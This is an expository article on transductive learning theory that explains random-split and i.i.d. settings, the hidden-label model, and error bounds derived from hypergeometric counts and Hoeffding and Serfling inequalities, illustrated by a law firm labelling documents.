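# Transductive learning: guarantees for a fixed test set known only through its inputs

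## What is transductive learning?

Transductive learning is a kind of machine learning in which the learner receives some labelled examples together with the exact items it has to label, and labels only those items. The more familiar kind, inductive learning, uses labelled examples to find a general rule for labelling unseen items. Learning theory provides error guarantees for both. These are upper bounds on the share of wrong answers that hold with a stated probability and can be proved before anyone checks the answers. A transductive guarantee covers only the finite list of items the learner was given, rather than the unlimited number of future items that an inductive guarantee covers.

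Suppose a law firm has 1,000 documents, each of which is either relevant to a dispute or not. A lawyer labels 100 of them, a program must label the other 900, and no more documents will arrive. An inductive learner would use the 100 to build a relevance rule for documents in general and then apply that rule to the 900. A transductive learner may look at the text of all 1,000 before it answers, and how it would label any other document does not matter. Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz (2016), in *Minimax Lower Bounds for Realizable Transductive Classification*, give the similar real-world example of finding every mention of a certain person in a thousand hours of recorded speech when the budget covers hand-labelling only a small fraction.

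### Terms

Each document is an *input*, $x$, and its correct answer is its *label*, $y$, here 1 for relevant and 0 for irrelevant. A *rule* gives a label to every possible input. The *hypothesis class*, $H$, is the set of rules that the learner chooses from, or that theorists compare the learner against. A simple class for the law firm contains all rules of the form "relevant if the word *pension* occurs at least $k$ times", with one rule for each whole number $k$.

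A *loss* measures how wrong a prediction is. For yes-or-no labels it is usually the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss over a set of points is the share of wrong labels. For a task such as guessing the year of a document, the distance between the guess and the true year makes more sense. The $m$ training points (100) and $u$ test points (900) together form the *full sample* of $n = m + u$ points (1,000), and the *split* is the division of the full sample into training and test points. Suppose the rule with $k = 3$ mislabels 50 of the 1,000 documents, 3 of them among the lawyer's 100. Its *training error* is then 3%, its *test error* is 47 out of 900, or 5.2%, and its *full-sample error* is 5%. The full-sample error is the average of the other two, weighted by the number of points in each set, so given the training error, a bound on the full-sample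 error also gives a bound on the test error.

The obvious learning method is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which picks a rule with the fewest training errors in the class. In the toy class, this means trying each $k$ on the lawyer's 100 documents and keeping the best.

The *VC dimension*, $d$, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how flexible a class is. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. A threshold $k$ on mentions of *pension* can label a document with three mentions either way, since $k = 3$ makes it relevant and $k = 4$ does not. But no threshold makes a document with two mentions relevant and one with five irrelevant, and a similar problem arises for any two documents, so $d = 1$. The class of upright rectangles in the plane, where a point counts as positive if it lies inside, has $d = 4$. A class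 with a larger $d$ has more ways to fit the training labels by luck.

A problem is *realizable* if some rule in the class labels every point correctly, which here means that some $k$ gets all the documents right. The *agnostic* case does not assume this, so a learner is judged more fairly by its *excess error*, which is its error minus that of the best rule in the class. If the best threshold is wrong on 5% of the documents and the learner is wrong on 8%, the excess error is 3 percentage points.

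### The inductive PAC guarantee

The standard form of inductive guarantee comes from Valiant's model of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. It assumes an unknown probability distribution $D$ over labelled points, from which the training points and all future points come independently. For an accuracy $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, it has the form

$$\Pr_{S \sim D^m}\big[\, L_D(f_S) \le \varepsilon \,\big] \;\ge\; 1 - \delta .$$

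Here $S$ is the training set of $m$ labelled points, $f_S$ is the rule the learner produces from it, and $L_D(f_S)$ is the probability that $f_S$ mislabels a fresh point from $D$. In the agnostic case, the excess error $L_D(f_S) - \min_{h \in H} L_D(h)$ replaces $L_D(f_S)$.

The training set is the only random thing in the formula. Once the lawyer's 100 documents are chosen, $f_S$ and $L_D(f_S)$ are fixed, although nobody can compute $L_D(f_S)$ without $D$. $L_D(f_S)$ describes future documents from the source, and the law firm expects none. If $L_D(f_S)$ is 5% and the 900 remaining documents are independent draws from $D$, the firm should expect 45 errors with a standard deviation of about 6.5, so 58 errors would not be very surprising. The assumption of independent draws is also doubtful, because the files of one company over a few years hardly look like independent draws from any distribution.

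### Three transductive set-ups

The law firm can supply the randomness itself by letting a computer choose at random which 100 documents the lawyer reads. In this *random-split setting*, Vapnik's Setting 1, the full sample is fixed and arbitrary, and the training set is a uniformly random choice of $m$ of its $n$ points. A guarantee states that, for every full sample, the test error is at most $\varepsilon$ for at least a fraction $1 - \delta$ of all possible splits. Here $n = 1{,}000$ and $m = 100$, so there are about $6 \times 10^{139}$ splits. The guarantee assumes nothing about the documents, but the choice must be random. If the lawyer took the top 100 documents from the pile, the guarantee would not justify $1 - \delta$ confidence in the result.

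Derbeko, El-Yaniv and Meir (2011), in *Explicit Learning Curves for Transduction and Application to Clustering and Compression Algorithms*, describe this version and note that Vapnik's original drew the full sample from a distribution before splitting it. They also note that choosing training points at random without replacement makes them dependent on one another, which complicates the proofs. The fixed version has become common. *Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction* (2025) writes the split as a uniformly random reordering of the $n$ points, of which the first $m$ get labels, and applies it to graphs, where the whole network is known from the start. Realizability is also a weaker assumption in this setting. In *Even Sharper Bounds for Transductive Learning and Its Applications* (2026), it requires only that some rule in the class be correct on the $n$ points.

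The *i.i.d. setting*, Vapnik's Setting 2, keeps the PAC assumption that training and test points are all independent draws from one unknown distribution, but the learner also sees the test inputs. Derbeko and colleagues average the test error over all draws of training and test points, whereas Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz take the error on the test set actually drawn, which is closer to what the law firm wants. Vapnik proved that if a bound on the gap between training and test error holds in the random-split setting for every full sample, it holds in the i.i.d. setting with the same probability, because drawing $n$ independent points and splitting them at random is equivalent to drawing the two sets separately. The converse does not follow, since an arbitrary full sample need not look like a draw from any distribution.

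The *hidden-label model* is the extreme case with a single test point, and much of the recent theory uses it. Dughmi (2025), in *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)*, traces it to David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth and describes it as a fill-in-the-blank game. An adversary chooses $n$ labelled points, and the label of one point, picked uniformly at random, is hidden. The learner sees everything else, including that point's input, and guesses the label. With one test point the test error can only be 0 or 1, so theorists measure its average over the choice of hidden point, for the worst set of points the adversary could pick. In the agnostic version they subtract the error of the best rule in the class on all $n$ points.

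Suppose the labels agree with some upright rectangle in the plane. A learner that picks any rectangle consistent with the visible labels is performing ERM, which works well in the PAC model once the sample is large. In the hidden-label model it can fail every time, because the adversary can arrange the points so that, whichever label is hidden, some consistent rectangle misclassifies the hidden point, and the learner may always pick such a rectangle. The learner can avoid this by choosing the smallest rectangle that contains the visible positive points. At most four points determine the smallest rectangle containing all the positive points, and hiding any other label leaves it unchanged, so the learner errs with probability at most $4/n$.

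*The price of multi-group transductive learning* (2026) contrasts the hidden-label model of transductive learning with online learning, where test points always come after the training points, whereas in the hidden-label model any of the $n$ points could equally have been the test point. *Two Dimensions Govern Agnostic Multiclass Transductive Learning* (2026) contrasts the model with PAC learning, where a proof may average over independent samples, while a transductive guarantee has to hold for every fixed population.

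The table compares the three set-ups with inductive PAC learning and with semi-supervised learning, where the learner gets both labelled and unlabelled inputs. It extends a comparison by Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz.

| Set-up | Fixed | Random | Seen by the learner | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive PAC learning | An unknown distribution $D$ | $m$ training points, independent draws from $D$ | The $m$ labelled points | Error on future data from $D$ |
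| Semi-supervised learning | An unknown distribution $D$ | $m$ training points and some unlabelled inputs, independent draws | The $m$ labelled points and the unlabelled inputs | Error on future data from $D$ |
| Random-split setting | All $n$ inputs and labels | Which $m$ points are for training | All $n$ inputs, $m$ labels | Error on the $u$ test points |
| i.i.d. setting | An unknown distribution $D$ | $m$ training and $u$ test points, independent draws | All $n$ inputs, $m$ labels | Error on the $u$ test points |
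| Hidden-label model | $n$ labelled points, chosen by an adversary | Which one label is missing | All $n$ inputs, $n - 1$ labels | Probability of a wrong guess |

### Transductive and semi-supervised learning

The rows for semi-supervised learning and the i.i.d. setting differ only in the last column. In both, the learner has labelled points and unlabelled inputs from the same source. The semi-supervised learner uses the unlabelled inputs to learn about the source and must predict labels for any input it may later produce, while the transductive learner must predict labels only for the unlabelled inputs it already has. *Inductive Semi-supervised Learning*, a set of lecture slides from Simon Fraser University, borrows an analogy from a 2005 work by Zhu in which transductive learning is like a take-home exam and inductive learning is like an in-class exam. Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz observe that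 the random-split learner has even more information. The $n$ inputs it is given are the whole population, so it lacks only $u$ labels.

The term "transductive" is used less consistently for algorithms. The standard example is the transductive support vector machine. An ordinary support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that has the widest margin on either side, and the transductive version also keeps the boundary away from the unlabelled test inputs. The Simon Fraser slides count the transductive version as inductive because its boundary can also label inputs outside the test set. *Semi-Supervised Learning* (Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien, 2006) ends with an invented dialogue on this question, based on real arguments among the editors and others, including Vapnik. One speaker calls an algorithm transductive if its solution depends on the test points, another thinks the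 difference lies in the philosophy of inference, and they never agree. Defining transduction by the quantity measured, as in the table, avoids this disagreement because it classifies problems rather than algorithms.

According to the dialogue, as the number of test points from the source grows without limit, labelling them all becomes induction with a known input distribution. So in the i.i.d. setting, transduction with a very large test set is close to semi-supervised learning with unlimited unlabelled data.

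### Vapnik's principle

Vapnik studied transduction because of a general maxim about inference from limited data, that one should not solve a more general problem as a step towards the one at hand. Vapnik's chapter in the same 2006 book applies the maxim to successively less general problems. Someone who needs a rule should not first estimate the probability density of the data, and someone who needs the rule's values only at certain points should not estimate the rule. Someone who only needs to act well may not need all the values. For example, a chemist looking for a few promising drugs among many candidates can pick the likeliest ones and leave the borderline cases undecided. The law firm needs 900 values, so on this view learning a relevance rule for all possible documents is an unnecessary step.

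Gammerman (2025), in *Inaugural Lecture Machine learning*, the text of a lecture from 1996, draws the detour as two sides of a triangle. Induction goes from particular examples to general knowledge, and deduction goes from general knowledge to particular cases. Transduction is the third side, going directly from the examples to the cases. Gammerman hoped that this shortcut would save computation and make the properties of learning algorithms easier to prove. The maxim is suggestive, but it is not a theorem. Solving a harder intermediate problem might do no harm, and *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006), the opening chapter of the book that Chapelle and colleagues edited, reported no experiments that supported the maxim separately from the benefit of having more unlabelled data.

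In a 1924 textbook, the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson distinguished induction from "eduction", his term for inference from particulars to particulars. In learning theory, the idea goes back to a 1974 book on pattern recognition by Vapnik and Chervonenkis. In 1977, Vapnik and Sterin published an application that used data from one medical clinic to classify patients at another. Vapnik recalled that transduction improved the results significantly, though the theory did not easily cover training and test patients from different clinics. His 1982 book, *Estimation of Dependences Based on Empirical Data*, made the problem precise and gave the first error bounds, whose values had to be tabulated by computer. His 1998 book, *Statistical Learning Theory*, describes the two settings that researchers still cite by number.

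### One test point and many

With a single test point and no restriction on the form of the rule, transduction and induction differ only in presentation. A transductive learner for one test point is a function $A(S, x)$ that takes the labelled set $S$ and the input $x$ and returns a label. For a fixed $S$, $A(S, \cdot)$ is a rule that labels every possible input, which is what an inductive learner produces. Programmers call this step from $A(S, x)$ to $S \mapsto A(S, \cdot)$ "currying". Conversely, running an inductive learner's rule on $x$ gives a transductive learner. The transductive learner doesn't have to write its rule down, and it may do all its work after $x$ arrives.

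The equivalence depends on the learner being free to use rules outside the hypothesis class. A learner that must produce a rule from the class is called *proper*. In the rectangle problem, a transductive learner may use a different rectangle for each $x$, so the region of inputs it would call positive may be irregular or in several pieces. For this reason, Dughmi describes transductive learners as improper by default. If the law firm had to show a judge one simple rule that it applied throughout, separately chosen answers would not be enough.

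With several test points, the equivalence no longer holds even when rules may take any shape, because the label of one test input can depend on the others. Suppose the lawyer has labelled a document with 2 mentions of *pension* as irrelevant and one with 10 mentions as relevant, and the learner gives the same label to inputs that form a cluster. If a test document with 6 mentions arrives with others that have 3, 4 and 5, they form a chain down to the irrelevant document, and the learner labels all four irrelevant. If the same document arrives with others that have 7, 8 and 9 mentions, the chain leads up to the relevant document, and the learner labels it relevant. No single rule can give both labels, because a rule gives a document with 6 mentions the same label whatever else is in the pile.

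In the dialogue in Chapelle and colleagues, one speaker proposes getting a rule from a transductive algorithm by giving it every possible input, one at a time, and recording the answers. This does yield a rule, but it comes from a different learner that never sees test documents together, so a guarantee for labelling 900 documents jointly does not automatically apply to it. Another speaker offers the digits of a handwritten zip code as the typical case for joint labelling, because one person wrote them all and an unclear digit is easier to read next to the others. A third objects that such digits are not independent draws from the distribution of all digits, so the example falls outside the i.i.d. setting.

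## How can a guarantee cover one fixed test set?

In the random-split setting, the documents and their labels are fixed, so the only randomness is in the split. A rule that makes many mistakes on the full sample can do well on the training points only if the split puts almost all of those mistakes in the test set. Few splits do that, and we can count them.

### Counting splits for one rule

Suppose someone picks a rule before the split, and let $k$ be the number of points in the full sample that it mislabels. (In the law firm's class $k$ was a threshold; from here on it counts errors.) Nobody knows $k$, but it does not depend on the split. The split sends some number $r$ of the mislabelled points to the training set and the other $k - r$ to the test set. There are $\binom{k}{r}$ ways to choose which mislabelled points go into training, and $\binom{n-k}{m-r}$ ways to fill the remaining training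 places with correctly labelled points. All $\binom{n}{m}$ splits are equally likely, so

$$\Pr[\,r \text{ training errors}\,] = \frac{\binom{k}{r}\binom{n-k}{m-r}}{\binom{n}{m}} .$$

This is the hypergeometric distribution, which also gives the chance of getting $r$ black marbles when drawing $m$ marbles without replacement from an urn of $k$ black and $n-k$ white ones.

Twenty points can be split into 10 training points and 10 test points in 184,756 ways. The table gives the number of these splits in which a rule makes no training errors.

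| Errors on the 20 points ($k$) | Splits with no training errors | Share of all splits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92,378 | 50% |
| 2 | 43,758 | 23.7% |
| 3 | 19,448 | 10.5% |
| 4 | 8,008 | 4.3% |
| 5 | 3,003 | 1.6% |
| 6 | 1,001 | 0.54% |
| 7 | 286 | 0.15% |

If the rule makes no training errors, all $k$ of its mistakes are in the test set. For a rule with four or more mistakes, this happens in at most 4.3% of splits, so at 95% confidence the rule makes at most 3 test errors. Three cannot be ruled out, because a rule with three mistakes makes no training errors in 10.5% of splits.

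The same method works with training errors. We discard every $k$ for which the probability of seeing at most the observed number of training errors is 5% or less, and use the largest remaining $k$ as the bound. With one training error, we discard $k = 7$ (2.9%) and keep $k = 6$ (7.0%), so the test set has at most 5 errors. The method is sound because it discards the true $k$ in at most 5% of splits.

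That 5% is a share of splits, calculated before the draw. It is not the probability that a rule with no training errors is bad, which also depends on how many bad rules people try. If the rule makes four mistakes and the split puts all of them in the test set, "at most 3" is false for that test set.

The law firm has 100 labelled documents and 900 to label. If a rule chosen in advance agrees with the lawyer on all 100, the count allows at most 28 errors on the other 900, or 3.1%.

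### From one rule to a whole class

A learner normally picks its rule after seeing the training labels, so the argument for a single rule no longer applies. ERM in particular is likely to pick a rule whose mistakes fell mostly in the test set. The usual fix is the *union bound*, which says that the probability of at least one of several bad events is at most the sum of their probabilities. With 10 candidate rules and a total allowance of 5%, each rule gets 0.5%. In the table, $k = 6$ has probability 0.54%, just too high to rule out, while $k = 7$ is ruled out. So, at 95% confidence, whichever of the ten rules the learner picks makes at most 6 test errors if it makes no training errors. The shares need not be equal, and the learner can give more of the 5% to the rules it expects to do well.

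The class of thresholds on mentions of *pension* is infinite, so dividing 5% equally among its rules leaves nothing for each. But if two rules give the same labels to all $n$ inputs, they have the same training and test error under every split, so the list needs only one of them. There are at most $2^n$ ways to label $n$ inputs, so any class reduces to a finite list of labellings.

A list of all $2^n$ labellings would be useless. With $n = 20$ it has 1,048,576 entries, so each is allowed a failure probability of only about one twenty-millionth. Even a rule that is wrong on all ten test points has a larger chance than that, one in 184,756, of making no training errors, so the guarantee can't rule it out. This is the correct result, because a class containing every labelling always contains one that is right on the training points and wrong everywhere else. The reduction helps when the class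 produces far fewer labellings. On 1,000 documents the thresholds produce at most 1,001, and if the learner sees that no document mentions *pension* more than 40 times, they produce at most 42. With no training errors, the law firm's limit of 28 test errors for one pre-chosen threshold rises to 61 for a list of 42 and to 89 for a list of 1,001.

For a class of VC dimension $d$, Sauer's lemma caps the number of labellings of $n$ points, $N$, at $(en/d)^d$ once $n \ge d$. For upright rectangles and 1,000 points, this cap is about $2 \times 10^{11}$, far smaller than $2^{1000}$. It enters the bounds only through its logarithm, about 26. Derbeko and colleagues point out that an inductive learner cannot shorten its list in this way, because it does not know the test inputs. Proofs of inductive bounds avoid the problem by introducing an imaginary second sample and averaging over it.

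The list may depend on all $n$ inputs, but it must not depend on which of them are in the training set. Suppose a labelling is wrong on ten of twenty points and is written down before the points are split at random into ten for training and ten for testing. The probability that all ten errors fall in the test set is 1 in 184,756. Someone who writes the labelling down after seeing the split can produce this result every time, so that probability no longer applies. The learner may still use the training labels to choose a labelling from the list. Recent theorems have the same condition. For example, the main inequality in *Even Sharper Bounds for Transductive Learning and Its Applications* is for a class fixed before the split.

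### Vapnik's implicit bound

Vapnik's bound applies the exact count to every labelling at once. Write $R_m$, $R_u$ and $R_n$ for a rule's training, test and full-sample error, and let $P(\varepsilon, k)$ be the share of splits in which a rule with $k$ errors has $R_u - R_m > \varepsilon$. This share is a sum of hypergeometric terms. Nobody knows $k$, so the bound takes the worst case:

$$\Gamma(\varepsilon) = \max_k \; P\!\left(\varepsilon\sqrt{k/n},\; k\right).$$

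Now let $\varepsilon^*$ be the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which $N\,\Gamma(\varepsilon) \le \delta$. By the union bound, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the split, every rule in the class satisfies

$$\frac{R_u - R_m}{\sqrt{R_n}} \le \varepsilon^* .$$

The square root is there because the gap between test and training error varies less for rules with few errors. For a rule that is wrong on 1% of points, the gap typically has about a third of the spread it has for a rule wrong on 10%. A single allowance wide enough for both rules would be much wider than necessary for the better one.

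The full-sample error in the denominator is unknown too, but it is the weighted average of $R_m$ and $R_u$. Squaring both sides and substituting gives a quadratic inequality in $R_u$, with the solution

$$R_u \le R_m + \frac{u\,\varepsilon^{*2}}{2n} + \varepsilon^*\sqrt{R_m + \left(\frac{u\,\varepsilon^*}{2n}\right)^2} .$$

When $R_m = 0$, the right-hand side is $u\,\varepsilon^{*2}/n$. For one rule with ten training points and ten test points, searching over all $k$ gives $\varepsilon^* \approx 0.775$, so the test error is at most 0.3, or 3 errors out of 10, which matches the direct count. Without the square root, the same search gives a bound of 4 errors.

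The bound is tight, and Derbeko and colleagues trace its slack to just two steps, the union bound and the maximum over $k$. Its drawback is that $\varepsilon^*$ has no formula, so it is hard to see how the bound changes with $m$, $u$ or the size of the class. Cortes and Mohri, in *On Transductive Regression*, replace $\varepsilon^*$ with an explicit quantity,

$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{2(m+u)}{mu}\,\ln\frac{N}{\delta}} .$$

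With no training errors, the bound simplifies to $R_u \le 2\ln(N/\delta)/m$, so doubling the number of labels $m$ halves it if $N$ stays the same.

Their main subject is predicting numbers, such as the year of a document. Two rules almost never predict exactly the same numbers, so counting labellings seems hopeless. They instead ask, for each threshold $t$, whether the loss on a point exceeds $t$. The answer is yes or no, so the count applies, and adding up the fraction of yes answers over all values of $t$ gives the average loss. The list then needs one entry for each pattern of answers that some rule and some threshold can produce on the $n$ points.

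### Hoeffding, Serfling and the factor $(m+u)/u$

A simpler route treats the training error as an average of $m$ zeros and ones drawn without replacement from a population of $n$. These draws are dependent, so the standard inequalities for independent draws do not apply directly, but in 1963 Wassily Hoeffding showed that the dependence does no harm. For any continuous convex function $f$, the expected value of $f(\text{sum})$ is no larger without replacement than with it. Taking $f$ to be an exponential carries the usual proof over from the independent case, and for one rule

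$$\Pr[\,R_n - R_m \ge C\,] \le e^{-2mC^2} .$$

With $N$ labellings, setting the right-hand side to $\delta/N$ gives $C = \sqrt{\ln(N/\delta)/(2m)}$.

This bounds the full-sample error, and the law firm wants the test error. Since $R_n = (mR_m + uR_u)/n$, subtracting $R_m$ from both sides gives $R_n - R_m = \frac{u}{n}(R_u - R_m)$. So

$$R_n \le R_m + C \quad\text{exactly when}\quad R_u \le R_m + \frac{m+u}{u}\,C .$$

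Hoeffding's inequality does not contain $n$, although it clearly should matter. If the lawyer labelled every document, the training error would equal the full-sample error exactly, but the inequality would still leave a gap. Robert Serfling's 1974 inequality corrects for this by multiplying the exponent by $n/(u+1)$. Each draw leaves fewer points for the next one, so there is less randomness left as the sample grows. Derbeko and colleagues combine Serfling's inequality with the union bound and the identity above to get, for equal shares of $\delta$ and the 0–1 loss,

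$$R_u \le R_m + \sqrt{\frac{m+u}{u}\cdot\frac{u+1}{u}\cdot\frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

The next table gives the largest number of test errors that each method allows at 95% confidence for a rule with no training errors.

| Method | 10 training, 10 test, one rule | 100 training, 900 test, one rule | 100 training, 900 test, 1,001 labellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact count | 3 | 28 | 89 |
| Cortes and Mohri | 5 | 53 | 178 |
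| Serfling | 5 | 116 | 211 |
| Hoeffding | 7 | 122 | 222 |

With one rule and 100 labels, the Serfling bound allows four times as many errors as the exact count. Most of the loss comes from using the same width for a rule with no training errors as for one that is wrong half the time. Little comes from ignoring $n$, since the Serfling bound allows only six fewer errors than Hoeffding's. The Serfling bound compares better when the training error is larger. In the curves that Derbeko and colleagues plot for a training error of 20%, with at least as many test points as training points, it follows Vapnik's bound closely. The exact count is the better choice for a real test set when a computer is available, while the formulas are useful for seeing how the guarantee behaves.

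Ai, Kuželka and Pelekis (2025), in *Concentration inequalities for the sum in sampling without replacement*, describe results on such inequalities as scarce. One useful extension covers quantities more complicated than an average. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2009), in *Stability Analysis and Learning Bounds for Transductive Regression Algorithms*, consider any quantity that does not depend on the order of the training points and that changes by at most $c$ when a training point is swapped with a test point. The probability that such a quantity exceeds its average by $\varepsilon$ is at most about $\exp(-2\varepsilon^2 n/(muc^2))$.

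Such an exchange changes the gap $R_u - R_m$ of a fixed rule by at most $1/m + 1/u$, which gives a bound much like Serfling's. The inequality also covers the rule that an algorithm produces from the data, without needing a list of labellings, provided that exchanging one point barely changes the algorithm's predictions. It can also be applied to the largest gap over a whole class, and Rademacher-type complexities estimate the average of that largest gap.

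### Small test sets

With 100 training and 900 test points, the factor $(m+u)/u$ is only 1.11. If the lawyer instead labels 900 documents and leaves 100, the factor is 10. Hoeffding's $C$ for one rule falls from 12.2% to 4.1%, but the bound on the test error rises from 13.6% to 41%, so the extra labels make the guarantee much weaker.

Part of this effect is real, because an average over 100 points varies more than an average over 900. The rest comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which does not account for the 900 labelled documents being nearly the whole population. *Exponential bounds for the hypergeometric distribution* (2015) describes a milder form of this weakness in Serfling's inequality, which appears when the sample is more than half the population, and credits Bardenet and Maillard with an improvement. George (2024), in *Hypergeometric Distribution Revisited*, gives a simple remedy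 for yes-or-no values. Choosing the training points also determines which points are left out, so one can apply Serfling's inequality to the points left out. This replaces $(u+1)/u$ with $(m+1)/m$ in the bound on the test error, which tightens the bound whenever $m > u$. For 900 labelled and 100 unlabelled documents the result is 12.9%, the same as Serfling's inequality gives for 100 labelled and 900 unlabelled.

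Both versions are close to $\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\tfrac1m + \tfrac1u\right)\ln(N/\delta)}$, so the smaller of the two sets controls the width. Mohri notes in the lecture slides *Transduction* that for large $m$ a bound of this type shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{u}$, whereas in the inductive case more training data always helps.

At $u = 1$ the formula exceeds 1 at 95% confidence, so it gives no guarantee. The exact count does much better. Suppose a pre-chosen rule makes no errors on 999 training points and one document is left. The rule can be wrong about that document only if it makes exactly one mistake among the 1,000 points and the split leaves out that point, which has probability 1 in 1,000. So a useful guarantee is possible even for a small test set, at least for rules with very few training errors.

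Explicit bounds have trouble reproducing this. When there are no training errors, the bound from Derbeko and colleagues tends to zero as $m$ grows, even when $u = 1$. But it contains a term $7\log(n+1)$ and is still above 1 for the law firm's 100 labels. The formula from Cortes and Mohri can instead give a bound that is too low. With 7 training points, one test point and one rule, it gives a test error of at most 0.86 at 95% confidence, which would mean no error, since the error on a single point is either 0 or 1. Yet a rule that mislabels one of the eight points is wrong on the test point in 1 split out of 8, more than the 5% allowed. Their formula therefore needs a test set that is not much smaller than the training set, as in the cases in the table.

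### From random splits to independent draws

Vapnik's theorem carries a bound $\varepsilon$ on the gap between training and test error from the random-split setting to the i.i.d. setting with the same failure probability $\delta$, provided that $\varepsilon$ does not depend on the composition of the full sample.

If $n$ labelled points are drawn independently and the first $m$ form the training set, every ordering of the points is equally likely, so averaging over all $n!$ orderings does not change the failure probability. For any particular set of $n$ points, that average is the share of splits in which the gap exceeds $\varepsilon$, which is at most $\delta$ by the random-split result. Averaging over all possible draws therefore gives a failure probability of at most $\delta$. The learner may use the test inputs in any way, since the random-split result already allows for that.

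The condition on $\varepsilon$ matters because independent draws can produce any full sample. A bound using Sauer's count, or the figure of 1,001 labellings, holds for every pile of 1,000 documents, so it gives one fixed $\varepsilon$ for independent draws. The figure of 42 doesn't hold for every pile, because another draw might include a document that mentions *pension* 300 times. The averaging still works if the learner recomputes the list for each pile, but then $\varepsilon$ varies from draw to draw, and nobody can state it before seeing the inputs.

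The proof uses nothing about the distribution except that all orders are equally likely. Derbeko and colleagues therefore left open whether analyzing the i.i.d. setting directly could give tighter bounds than going through the worst possible full sample.

### New points and non-random splits

The random-split guarantee does not extend to a 1,001st document. A rule could label all 1,000 documents correctly and every other document incorrectly, and its full-sample error would still be zero. The i.i.d. setting allows guarantees about future documents only because it assumes they are drawn independently from the same distribution as the sample.

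The guarantee also fails without a random split. If the lawyer labels the oldest 100 documents, a rule that fails only on recent ones never makes a training error. Redrawing the split until the rule looks perfect also invalidates the 95% guarantee. In the example with 20 points, a rule with four mistakes has no training errors in 4.3% of splits, so the chance of drawing such a split within 16 attempts is better than even.

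A draw that is random but uneven is a less serious problem. For example, a firm might give long documents a higher chance of selection. The splits are then not equally likely, so the hypergeometric formula fails. *Large Deviations Inequalities for Unequal Probability Sampling Without Replacement* (Foster and Hart, 2024) proves tail bounds for some simple procedures of this kind. These procedures need the selection chances in advance, and a lawyer who picks up whatever is nearest cannot supply them.

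## Why does it matter how training and test points are ordered and paired?

The counts in the last section assume that every split is equally likely, which can be false even when every document has the same chance of selection. For example, the law firm could arrange its documents in pairs and toss a coin to decide which member of each pair the lawyer reads. Many splits could then no longer occur. A learner who knows about the pairs may also be able to work out some test labels without a relevance rule.

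### Exchangeability

A random list $(Z_1, \dots, Z_n)$ is *exchangeable* if reordering it leaves its joint distribution unchanged, meaning that $(Z_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, Z_{\sigma(n)})$ has the same distribution for every permutation $\sigma$ of the positions. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are marbles drawn without replacement from an urn, although those draws are not independent. With five black and five white marbles, the first and the tenth are each black with probability 1/2, but if the first is black, the second is black with probability 4/9.

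In the random-split setting, shuffling the documents in the firm's archive produces an exchangeable list, whatever they contain and whatever order they were in. Because of this symmetry, each test point could just as easily have been a training point, so training errors carry information about test errors. Vapnik uses the same symmetry to go from random splits to independent draws, and conformal prediction relies on it when ranking a test point among the training points.

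### Paired splits

Four documents $a, b, c, d$ can be split into two training and two test documents in six ways. If the firm pairs $a$ with $b$ and $c$ with $d$, then tosses a coin to decide which document in each pair goes into training, only four splits remain, since the training set can't be $\{a, b\}$ or $\{c, d\}$. With ten pairs, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible splits, compared with 184,756 when the ten training documents are drawn uniformly from all twenty.

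Pairwise exchangeability is also a weaker symmetry than exchangeability. A list of pairs is *pairwise exchangeable* if swapping a training point with its own test partner leaves the joint distribution unchanged, even if other reorderings change it. Suppose each pair is two documents from one client, and each client writes in a different style. Swapping a client's two documents leaves the distribution unchanged, but moving a document to another client's place changes it. Every exchangeable list is pairwise exchangeable, but this example shows that the converse is false.

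For a rule chosen before the coin tosses, let $e_i$ and $e_i'$ be its errors (0 or 1) on the training and test members of pair $i$. Then

$$R_u - R_m = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} (e_i' - e_i).$$

A pair adds zero to the gap if the rule is right on both members or wrong on both, however the coin lands. If the rule errs on exactly one member, the pair adds $+1/m$ or $-1/m$ with equal probability. With $s$ such pairs, the gap has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{s}/m$.

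Suppose 100 documents form 50 pairs, one document from each pair is randomly assigned to the test set, and a rule makes 20 errors on the 100 documents. If all 20 errors fall in different pairs, the difference between test and training error has standard deviation $\sqrt{20}/50 \approx 0.089$. If 16 of the errors fill eight pairs and the other 4 fall in different pairs, it is $\sqrt{4}/50 = 0.040$. A uniform split gives 0.080 in both cases. Pairing therefore helps when partners resemble each other, for instance when they are drafts of one letter that a rule tends to get right or wrong together. It slightly increases the standard deviation when the errors are spread across different pairs.

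A guarantee has to cover the worst case, because nobody knows where the errors are. If the $k$ errors are in $k$ different pairs, the training set has no errors only when all $k$ coins send the mislabelled document to the test set, which has probability $2^{-k}$. The table compares this probability with the one for a uniform split of 20 documents.

| Errors on the 20 points | No training errors, uniform split | No training errors, ten pairs, errors in different pairs |
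|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 23.7% | 25% |
| 3 | 10.5% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 3.1% |

At 95% confidence, the uniform split limits a rule with no training errors to 3 test errors, and the paired split limits it to 4. If a list of $N$ labellings is fixed before the coin tosses, the paired split limits any labelling on the list with no training errors to $\log_2(N/\delta)$ test errors at confidence $1-\delta$, regardless of the number of pairs.

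### What the design gives away

These limits apply to labellings fixed before the split. A learner can do much better or much worse if it uses what the design implies about the labels.

Suppose that 5 of 10 documents are relevant, the other 5 are irrelevant, and one label is hidden. If the hidden label is "relevant", the visible labels are 4 relevant and 5 irrelevant, so a learner that predicts the majority label answers "irrelevant". If the hidden label is "irrelevant", it answers "relevant", so it is always wrong. A learner that knows the labels are evenly split can count the visible ones and always be right, without reading the documents.

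This example is consistent with a random-split guarantee. The majority learner chooses between two constant rules, each wrong on 5 of the 10 documents, and always picks the one that makes only 4 errors on the visible labels. If the labels came from independent fair coin tosses, the visible ones would give no information about the hidden one, and the majority learner would be right half the time. Fixing the ten labels in advance makes them depend on one another, as with the marbles.

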